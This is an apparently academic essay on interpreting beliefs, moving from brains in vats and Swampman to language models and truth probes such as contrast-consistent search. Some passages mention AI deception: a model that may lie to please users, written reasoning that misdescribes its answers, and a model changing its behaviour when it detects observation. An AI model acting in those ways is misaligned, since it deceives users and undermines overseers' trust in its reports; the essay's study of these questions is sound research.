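Davidson's policy of maximising truth implied that McGinn's brain in a vat had true beliefs about electrodes. Maximising knowledge has a similarly odd result. The brain can't know that it has hands, because it has none, but perhaps it knows that it is having sensations of a certain kind. If so, taking its "hand" concept to refer to those sensations maximises its knowledge. Williamson could resist this, since he thinks people know less about their own experience than they suppose. But if the brain also knew very little about its sensations, it might have almost no beliefs at all. Siantonas dislikes both results, and thinks we should interpret the brain as having false beliefs about hands and chairs.

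His theory allows this because the interpreter has to ignore the vat. Human eyes and brains evolved together, so it is normal for light from a chair to cause an experience of seeing one, while the same experience in a vat needs a special explanation. In normal circumstances, the brain would know a great deal about chairs if its "chair" concept referred to them, so the concept does refer to chairs. The brain is therefore wrong when it thinks there is a chair in front of it.

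The brain in the vat can't so easily think about particular people. Suppose it seems to see a woman running her hands through her hair, and by coincidence a woman who looks exactly like that is doing the same thing beside the vat. The brain isn't thinking about her, because normally any woman with that appearance could have caused the experience. But if the machine feeds it the complete text of a real biography of Wellington, the brain can think about Wellington, since the book contains enough detail that is true only of him.

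In 1987 Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect replica of a healthy man that forms by chance in a swamp. Light from a bog enters Swampman's eyes, and he walks around the bog. Anyone who thinks that content comes from evolutionary function has to deny that he believes there is a bog there, just as Williams denied that Sally's duplicate had a reason to believe there was a tomato. Siantonas says that Swampman does believe it. His origin was abnormal, but his eyes, nerves and brain now work together in a regular way. When he seems to see a bog, the ordinary explanation is that light from a bog has reached his eyes, while a mirage would need a special explanation. If he couldn't easily have been wrong, he knows that the bog is there.

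Siantonas is less certain that Swampman's brain counts as a system for forming beliefs, since nothing ever gave it that purpose. He compares it with a broken power cable that holds up someone's trousers, even though it was made to carry electricity. Swampman's brain takes in information and guides him around bogs, and Siantonas tentatively concludes that this is enough for it to count.

He then combines the two cases by imagining a replica of a human brain that forms by chance inside a vat that is already running. It has never had eyes and has no ancestors who did, so its normal input is signals from the machine, and light from chairs plays no part. Siantonas therefore doubts that it has false beliefs about chairs, and suggests that it may instead know something about what the machine tracks. If so, this brain and one taken from a human skull could have exactly the same neurons firing and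 still have very different beliefs. McGinn found a similar consequence of Davidson's theory incredible, and Siantonas himself used McGinn's point against the suggestion that the human brain in the vat has hardly any beliefs.

### The agent's evidence and the interpreter's standards

Williams and Williamson both hope to show that what someone believes doesn't depend on who is interpreting them. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Williams thinks it would be bizarre for one person's beliefs to depend on another's projects, since those projects are themselves attitudes that would need interpreting. Williamson criticises Davidson for assuming that nobody can have attitudes unless interpreters could find evidence of them. Two interpreters may still disagree about what Mira calls "dulo", but on either theory at most one is right.

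They can also partly capture how an agent conceives of things. Because they assign contents to particular concepts in her head, they can attribute to Thea two concepts of Venus that she doesn't realise are of the same planet. An interpreter who listed only the objects her beliefs are about would miss this.

Maximising rationality usually takes better account of the agent's evidence, as long as we mean the evidence she actually uses. In one of Siantonas's cases, Suzy sees a red beanbag and a blue one at a party. Her host, who is usually honest, tells her that trick lighting would make the first bag look red whatever its colour, and that the second is really red. This is false, but she has no reason to doubt him. She ignores him, and the next day she remembers "that one, which was red". Her total evidence suggests that the blue bag was the red one, so an interpreter who made her beliefs match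 that evidence would take her to mean the blue bag. But she is surely thinking of the bag she saw as red. Siantonas points out that ignoring her host was irrational on any reading, and that once she has done so, it is more rational for her to believe what she saw than the opposite.

The theory takes less account of Nadia's own standards. After two late trains, she was almost sure that the third would be late, so she took a slow bus. If she was too hasty, an interpreter who wants to make her rational has a motive to say that she was less sure and likes buses. Williams can resist this, because his theory covers everything that Nadia is disposed to do. If she liked buses, she would have taken one before the trains were late. The interpreter would have to say that two late trains suddenly made her like buses, which is harder to justify than slight haste. The most rational interpretation can therefore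 still make Nadia somewhat irrational, if every alternative makes her more so.

Ada, the intuitionist, has a stronger complaint. Suppose her opponents are right about logic and everyone ought to accept "*p* or not *p*". An interpreter can then make her out to be more rational by reinterpreting her "or", but this removes a disagreement that she insists is real. Williams would say that the standard is what is really justified, not what the interpreter thinks is justified, so the interpreter has no special authority over her. If Ada is right about logic, her opponents need the charitable translation. But if she is wrong, an interpreter who follows this theory still judges her by a standard she rejects, and may translate her words so that she no longer counts as mistaken.

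Maximising knowledge does less to correct an agent's standards, because it doesn't penalise her for believing things on bad grounds. The man who reads faces can still be interpreted as guessing from them. But maximising knowledge does little to settle what Nadia believes. She doesn't know that the third train will be late, whether she puts the chance at 90 per cent or 55, so both readings may give her the same amount of knowledge. Siantonas argues that a theory of this kind loses nothing by considering beliefs and not actions, but what Nadia does next is the best evidence her interpreter has.

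The more common complaint about knowledge is that it depends on facts the agent can't detect. Suppose Rogier has a twin who spends his first day in a region where all the barns are real. Everything looks the same to both men, and they coin the same word. On Williamson's basic theory, Rogier's "barnia" covers fake barns on the first evening, while his twin's may cover only real ones. Williamson can reply that people don't know their own minds perfectly, and may know the landscape in front of them better than they know their own experience. Burge's man with the pain in his thigh also means something by "arthritis" that he can't discover by reflection. But that man intends to use the word as his doctor does, whereas Rogier made his word up, and would say on the first evening that a wall with nothing behind it wasn't a barnia.

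Siantonas's theory agrees with Rogier here, because it takes account of what he would say if he looked behind the wall. The theory removes only some of the dependence on undetectable facts. The human brain in the vat and the replica that formed there by chance could have the same experiences and the same dispositions to react to them. Each would say that it was looking at a chair, and neither could tell from its own point of view whether it was mistaken about furniture or saying something true about a machine.

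## Interpreting a language model from what it says and does

Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew everything about Karl as a physical system. Nobody knows this much about a human, but engineers come close with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can record every number inside the model, run it again from the same starting point and see what it would have done with a different question.

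Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program then selects one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To train a model, developers have it predict a huge amount of human writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until it predicts well. They usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, but its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, change with every prompt.

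### From computations to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to do for AI systems what Lewis wanted to do for Karl. In what Chalmers calls computational interpretation, the interpreter works out a system's attitudes from the algorithm it runs, the states it is in and, where they matter, its surroundings.

The aim is a "thought log", a running record of what the system believes and wants. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records that the system has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, therefore has the goal of making this move, and makes it. A list of topics would not be enough, because if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a system that represents an earthquake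 may believe that one has happened or be trying to cause one.

No log could be complete, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations, and not those stored in its weights. He also allows for attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of getting it to 70.

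To compile the log, an interpreter needs a theory of what gives a state its content, and Chalmers finds two main sources of content in existing theories. One is information, meaning that a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. The other is use, or what the state leads the system to do. For example, there is evidence from information that part of a network represents cats if it becomes active whenever the text is about cats, and evidence from use if strengthening that activity makes the model talk about cats. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use does better with these but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has, so many philosophers now combine the two. Lewis's requirement of fit also combines them, since a belief has to respond to evidence and help to produce action.

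Complete records don't remove the problems Lewis faced. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd interpretations would fit the chess player too, such as that it wants to lose and always does whatever serves its goals least. Knowing its mechanism would help only if we also knew what makes part of a mechanism a goal. Chalmers says nobody has a complete theory of this, and he expects the project to take decades. But he assumes that a system will generally do what it believes will satisfy its desires, because this is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. Lewis excluded perverse interpretations of Karl in the same way.

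### Whether language models have attitudes

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that interpretationists already have reason to credit models with beliefs, desires and intentions. On their version of interpretationism, a system has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use, but it predicts almost nothing, because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall.

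Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what she is like. It replies that she does research, holds office hours and reads French. This reply would be hard to predict from the model's weights, but we could have predicted it by supposing that the model believes what we told it. Beliefs can help explain a model's answers even when it makes something up. If it says, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say her office is in Cambridge. If its answers on every subject were hopelessly inconsistent, Lederman and Mahowald would expect interpretationists to deny that it had any beliefs.

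This may make it too easy to be a believer. Lederman and Mahowald accept that spiders and fish are believers. They exclude ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, because its stored responses explain its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than beliefs would. But this reasoning doesn't exclude Blockhead. If its table of responses is too large for anyone to use, beliefs and desires are the best practical guide to what it will do. Anyone who agrees with Robert Williams about Blockhead needs a further condition on a system's internal workings.

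Lederman and Mahowald's other argument is about names. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. Most of a model's words might get their meaning from the human writing it learned from, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original, but nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before. On the standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular person, so perhaps the model had such an intention.

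The case would be stronger if it were clear whom the model meant. It could have meant Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. Choosing whoever fits the description best is Wilson's method, which gave the wrong answer in the case of Hana and Gödel. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with the view that the invented name doesn't refer to anyone.

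Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They argue that models have internal states that represent the world, but that belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act. Some of the best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. Given a task, they divide it into steps, write code, test it and change their plans when a test fails. But the user sets the goal, and many of these agents start each session with no memory of the last. A small change in the wording of a question can also change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

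Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models lack. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is false, because she meant the animal. An interpreter who tried to make her statement true would misunderstand her. Her intention needn't be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

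They give several reasons for denying that models have even this kind of intention. A model receives only numbers that stand for tokens, and "bat" has the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. Each token is also chosen partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among words that would all express the same thought.

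Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a token's number is only a starting point, and that the model adjusts its representation of each token in light of the tokens before it. Its internal state for "bat" can therefore be different after a sentence about wickets than after one about caves. Neither this difference nor the shared number is enough to show whether the model has two concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, used just as often, but with very different meanings. A model trained on this community's writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. However, McGinn's brain in a vat and its twin also had the same neurons firing, and Davidson would still have given them different beliefs. Anyone who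 thinks that history helps determine content can say the two models' words differ in meaning even though their weights are the same.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can use a name to refer to someone because it learned the name from people who were already using it, much as Hana refers to Gödel. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Hana can borrow a name only if she intends, at least implicitly, to use it as her source did. In an example of Kripke's, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

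On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, readers supply the meaning of a model's text by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and should choose the interpretation they can expect to learn the most from. Readers then interpret the text according to their own interests, which does no harm if there is no agent to misunderstand. But even if readers supply the meaning, it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences without understanding them still has beliefs.

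### Which agent and what evidence

Before applying any constraint, an interpreter has to decide whose attitudes to look for. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to play a physician of 1650, and it says that fevers come from an excess of yellow bile. In another conversation, the same network gives an accurate account of malaria. If the network is the agent, it has contradicted itself. Treating the physician as the agent removes the contradiction, but he exists only for the length of one conversation.

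Goldstein and Levinstein consider two possible explanations for this sort of inconsistency. Each session might produce a separate agent, so one could play chess with no interest in the poetry another is writing. Or there might be a single agent with a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, that tells different people different things. Its changing answers would then be evidence that it lies rather than that it lacks beliefs.

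Either choice could be right, but an interpreter who introduces a new agent whenever the answers change can fit almost anything, as Nadia's interpreter could if he chose a new *k* for every subject. The interpreter of a language model therefore needs a reason besides a better fit to divide the agent, such as a clear instruction to play a part. Even then, Lewis's rule about kinds is a reason to be careful. The physician and the expert on malaria run on the same network, like two calculators of the same model, so a state that normally represents malaria in that network should do so in both.

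The interpreter also has to decide what counts as the model's evidence. If the training text counts, a model has more evidence than any human. Or training could be part of what gives the model its initial probabilities, Lewis's *P*, and its evidence *e* would be only the prompt and whatever it finds with its tools. Suppose a model finished training in March and names the wrong mayor in October, after an election in May. If the training text is its evidence, its mistake is as reasonable as that of the woman whose phone had frozen, though the model was careless if it could have searched the web and didn't.

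The philosopher Grace Helton argued that nobody has a belief they couldn't change in response to strong evidence against it. This seems to count against treating what is stored in a model's weights as beliefs, because the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from examples and corrections during a conversation. So Helton's argument might allow a model to have active beliefs even if it had no stored ones.

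### Errors that no human being would make

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can easily explain the mistake about the mayor, because people also rely on old news. But no person has learned about the world by predicting billions of sentences, or received words as numbered pieces. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a short word. Few literate adults would do that with the word in front of them, so it won't help the interpreter to imagine being in the model's place. Henderson's version does better because it relies on a theory of how the agent works. The miscount is unsurprising given that the model never received the letters one by one.

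Some of what a language model does may have an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald compare such an explanation to the biological explanation of shivering. People shiver and make slips of the tongue for reasons that have little to do with what they think, and we still credit them with beliefs. Likewise, a model may pass a test of logical reasoning only because certain words went with the right answers during training. We can explain that result by the model's training and still explain other things it does by its beliefs.

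Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle with a long-standing one in the social sciences: how to understand strange behaviour in other cultures, and whether it is ever right to call it irrational. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches developed there can also help us decide when to regard a language model's behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

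Suppose a model always chooses the first option in a multiple-choice question, even when we reorder the options. The option's position predicts its answers, and no belief about the subject does. But if the model changes its answer only when a user who claims to be an expert disagrees, it may be treating that claim as a reason to change its answer. A pluralist can accept both explanations of the same model. He shouldn't dismiss a belief just because it came from the training text, since people's beliefs often come from their schoolbooks.

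### One myth in forty conversations

An example with invented details and counts shows how much an interpretation depends on the choice of constraint. People often say, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. Suppose an interpreter raises the subject with a model in 40 separate conversations. Half the prompts are casual, such as a request for a fun fact about the Wall, and half ask for a carefully checked answer. The model has no search tool, and in each conversation it either repeats the myth or denies it.

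| Prompt | Repeats the myth | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 18 | 2 |
| Asks for a checked answer | 3 | 17 |

The wording of the prompt clearly matters. If the 21 repetitions had been spread at random over the 40 conversations, the chance of finding at least 18 of them in the casual half would be about 1 in 600,000. But the interpreter can explain the difference in four ways:

- On the myth reading, the model believes the myth, but gives careful questioners the denial they expect.
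- On the figure-of-speech reading, it means something else, and "visible from the Moon" is just a casual way of saying "enormous".
- On the truth reading, it knows better, but tells casual questioners what they expect to hear.
- On the unsettled reading, it has no settled belief, and what it says depends on the prompt.

An interpreter who counts true statements will choose the figure-of-speech reading, which makes all 40 true. But that reading gives "visible" and "Moon" a special sense in casual conversations about this one wall. Simplicity and naturalness count against it, as simplicity did against the complicated meaning for "nuru". Davidson's interpreter would probably prefer the truth reading, which gives the model a true belief and explains its false statements. But he starts from the sentences an agent holds true, so he would first have to decide that the model was sincere with careful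 questioners and not with casual ones.

Maximising rationality or knowledge also favours the truth reading, if the training text counts as evidence. That text presumably includes both the myth and reliable corrections of it, and a reasonable reader would believe the corrections. If the model believes them because they are reliable, it may know that the Wall isn't visible from the Moon. It doesn't know this on the myth reading or the unsettled reading.

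The principle of humanity gives a less definite answer, because a person who repeats the myth at a party and denies it in an exam may have known better all along or may never have made up her mind. Henderson's interpreter would look at how models learn. If casual writers tend to repeat the myth and careful writers tend to correct it, a model that had learned to imitate both would produce this pattern without having any settled belief. McGinn's interpreter couldn't begin without knowing what experiences the model has, if any.

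Chalmers would lean towards the unsettled reading. When a model's answer depends on how someone asks, he takes this to suggest that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. But if each conversation has its own agent, every agent could be settled, with perhaps 21 believing the myth and 19 not believing it.

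Lewis's requirement of fit doesn't decide between the myth, truth and unsettled readings. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to the myth, *v* the value it places on being accurate, and *x* the value it places on saying what the questioner expects. Assume that casual questioners expect the myth and careful ones expect a denial. With a casual questioner, repeating the myth is worth *qv* + *x* and denying it is worth (1 − *q*)*v*. With a careful one, repeating it is worth *qv* and denying it is worth (1 − *q*)*v* + *x*. The table shows which answer is worth more when *v* is 10.

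| Probability of the myth | If *x* is 9 | If *x* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (myth reading) | Repeats it to casual questioners, denies it to careful ones | Repeats it to both |
| 0.1 (truth reading) | Repeats it to casual questioners, denies it to careful ones | Denies it to both |
| 0.5 (unsettled reading) | Repeats it to casual questioners, denies it to careful ones | Repeats it to casual questioners, denies it to careful ones |

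A model without a settled belief need not give the myth a probability of one half, but one half is the simplest case. When *x* is 9, all three readings predict the pattern the interpreter found, apart from five exceptions that random token sampling could explain. He therefore has to make the questioner's expectations matter less relative to accuracy. For instance, he could keep the casual tone but add that an engineer will use the answer to design a camera for a lunar lander. If the model then denied the myth to everyone, this would support the truth reading.

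Mentioning an engineer may also prompt the model to imitate careful writing, and so deny the myth whatever it believes. To test for this, the interpreter could have careful questioners make clear that they expect to hear the myth. The model would then repeat it if it mainly wanted to say what people expected, but would still deny it if it was imitating careful writers.

He could also avoid the familiar phrase and ask which human structures an astronaut on the Moon could see, or from how far away someone could see a wall a few metres wide. A model that believed the myth should name the Wall and give an enormous distance. If it used the phrase only as a figure of speech, it should readily agree, even in casual conversation, that nobody on the Moon could see the Wall.

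### Whether to begin with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attributing attitudes to a model requires testing its behaviour in varied circumstances. They criticise researchers who list the features of belief, look for an internal state that has them and conclude that the state is a belief. On one such list, the states must be accurate, fit together, occur across different topics and help to produce what the model says. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations.

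Friedman and Duede's main objection is that this method can't distinguish belief from acceptance, a state described by the philosopher Michael Bratman. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions and is reasonably consistent, so it could meet most or all of the conditions on the list. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief stays much the same across contexts and responds to evidence. To find out which state an agent is in, we have to change the stakes and the evidence and see what it does. A model might likewise accept the myth about the Great Wall for the purposes of small talk without believing it.

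With a language model, they propose varying its training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They borrow this approach from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone. In another of Krakauer's examples, researchers studying fish that use electric fields to find their way in the dark had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When the researchers watched the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

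Friedman and Duede also think that evidence from inside a model is hard to interpret without a wider view of its behaviour. The philosopher Iwan Williams considered a case in which Claude, writing a rhyming couplet, had apparently planned to end with "hat", but the alternative "cat" still influenced what it wrote. He took this as evidence against a real intention, since someone who intends to do one thing has normally stopped considering others. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available.

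Those who look inside models can reply that behaviour is often poorer evidence than a model's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein say that we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to them, so they expect the question of belief to become easier for philosophers who think of beliefs as internal representations. Chalmers notes that the reasoning a model writes before answering often misdescribes what led to the answer. Friedman and Duede accept that such reports can mislead, and that a model may change its behaviour if it detects that someone is observing it.

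The electric fish research supports both sides. Watching the fish hunt taught researchers which signals to try, but watching alone would not have revealed the filter. An interpreter can likewise examine a model's activations while changing the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are precise enough to separate belief from acceptance in this way, but better probes could overcome that objection. Suppose a probe found that the model represented the myth as false in both casual and careful conversations. This would support the truth reading, which the 40 answers alone could not establish. But the interpreter would still have to show that the model used this representation, by changing it and seeing whether the model's answers changed.

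## Reading beliefs from a model's internal states

An interpreter who wants to know whether a model believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon could run that sentence through the model and use a probe to read the resulting activations. But nothing inside a model marks activations as beliefs, so whoever trains the probe has to decide what it should detect, and any decision imposes a constraint on interpretation. One method trains the probe to match a person's opinion of which sentences are true as closely as possible. Another uses no human opinions and trains the probe to find something that changes consistently when a sentence is negated.

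### Training a probe on labelled sentences

The first method has five steps.

1. The interpreter collects sentences, about half of them true, and labels each true sentence 1 and each false one 0.
2. He runs each sentence through the model and records the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the model's calculations. He usually takes them from the end of the sentence, because the model processes text from left to right.
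3. The probe receives the activations but not the sentence. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.
4. He adjusts the probe's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The model itself doesn't change.
5. He tests the probe on new sentences.

If *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ are the activations and *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are the probe's weights, the total is *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ and the output is

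*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

If the total is positive, the output is above one half and the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers call the list of weights a "truth direction" because it defines a direction in the space of possible activations.

The last step, testing the probe on new sentences, is essential. A layer may have 4,096 activations, and with that many weights to adjust, the interpreter could almost always fit the labels of 1,000 sentences perfectly, even if he had assigned them at random. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the model's activations probably differ between true and false sentences, or between two groups that largely coincide with them.

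In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained slightly more complicated probes on sentences about five subjects, such as animals and cities, and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements they had not been trained on.

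This method is a form of agreement-maximising, because the probe is matched to the labels and not the facts. If the labeller marks "Humans have five senses" as true because textbooks say so, a probe that tracks what textbooks say will fit his labels better than one that tracks the truth. The interpreter who thought all the animals in the pond were frogs would prefer a probe that reproduced his mistake. He has less freedom than he had with Mira, since he can't choose new meanings for the model's words and can only use differences that exist in its activations. But there are many such differences, and he selects the one that best fits his labels.

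### A probe that overlooks the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." On negated scientific statements, their probes were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, but the new probes still classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated scientific statements correctly.

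A simplified example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose the activations contain two values, *T* and *C*. *T* is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. *C* is 1 if the sentence would be true without the word "not", and −1 if it would be false. In sentences without "not", *T* and *C* are always equal, so a probe trained only on such sentences can rely on either. The table compares two probes that mix them in different proportions.

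| Sentence | *T* | *C* | 2*T* + *C* | *T* + 2*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both probes classify the first two sentences correctly. The probe that relies mostly on *C* gets both negated sentences wrong, as if the word "not" were missing.

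In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model with 32 layers. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes systematically classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Probes on the middle layers handled negation well. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers, so the choice of layer alone doesn't explain their result. Their model may have been less capable. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the truth direction for sentences without "not" became more consistent with the general one as models became more capable.

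Adding negations to the training sentences removes one misleading feature but leaves others. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". To separate these from truth, the interpreter would need true sentences that scientists reject or that are impossible to check, and he can't label those with confidence.

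### Looking for coherence instead of agreement

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. They worried that models might learn to repeat human errors, or to produce falsehoods that human judges couldn't detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

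For each question, they write one text that answers yes, *x*⁺, and one that answers no, *x*⁻. For example, *x*⁺ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and *x*⁻ "Are cats mammals? No". They record the activations for both texts, then subtract the average for all the yes texts from each yes text, and do the same for the no texts. This is supposed to stop the probe from simply detecting the word "yes". The probe converts each set of activations into a probability that the text is true, and they adjust its weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

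[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when either probability is close to 0, and it keeps the probe from giving every text a probability of one half. The table shows the loss for the question about cats.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
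| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one implies that cats are mammals and the other implies that they aren't. Coherence alone therefore doesn't show which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to decide without labels.

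Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7 per cent of the time.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggests that the model still represented the right answers internally when it gave wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that the model was copying errors it represented as wrong, because Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the opening questions had correct answers. The unfamiliar format may have caused the errors.

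### Random words and Alice's opinions

Davidson combined coherence with the assumption that most of a speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are true. Contrast-consistent search drops that assumption and requires only coherence. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that almost any feature can meet this requirement.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is (*h* − *h*)² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, whether or not *h* is related to the right answer. Training may not find such a probe, though, and a simple probe may not be able to calculate every such rule. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments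 to see what happens in practice.

In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, because many of them had learned to detect which word had been added instead. Probes that differed only in their random starting weights learned different things.

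They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. Each prompt said that Alice was an expert and gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been tracking her opinion itself. The prompt ended with a verdict on the review, and a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the verdict was the same word Alice had used.

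A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except that she deliberately misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the next text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

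Levinstein and Herrmann found an even simpler failure with LLaMA 30b. On plain sentences paired with their negations, their probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At two of the three layers they tried, the probes gave an average probability of more than 0.96 to sentences without "not" and less than 0.04 to sentences with it. The probes had learned to detect the negation, although subtracting the averages should have prevented this. A probe can achieve a low loss by tracking any feature that is always present in one sentence of a pair and absent from the other.

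Stricter rules of coherence would exclude some of these features, but not the most troublesome ones. For any sentence, the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", add up to 1, just as they do for truth and falsehood. The beliefs of a consistent character are coherent too, and Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have features for what different cultures, political groups and famous people believe, because these help to predict what people write. Stricter rules could even make things worse, because if a model's own beliefs are slightly inconsistent, as people's are, a probe for the beliefs of a fictional logician would score better than a probe for the model's own.

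Lucy's belief that York vanished whenever she left it was also coherent, and Robert Williams needed a further test to exclude it. Contrast-consistent search has no such test, so the coherent feature it finds depends on the probe's starting weights and on how prominent each feature is in the activations. In the experiments, a random word was sometimes more prominent than the truth.

### How far truth probes generalise

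In more recent work, researchers have mostly used labelled sentences to test whether a probe trained on one kind of sentence works on another. They often measure this by the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the probe always gets the order wrong.

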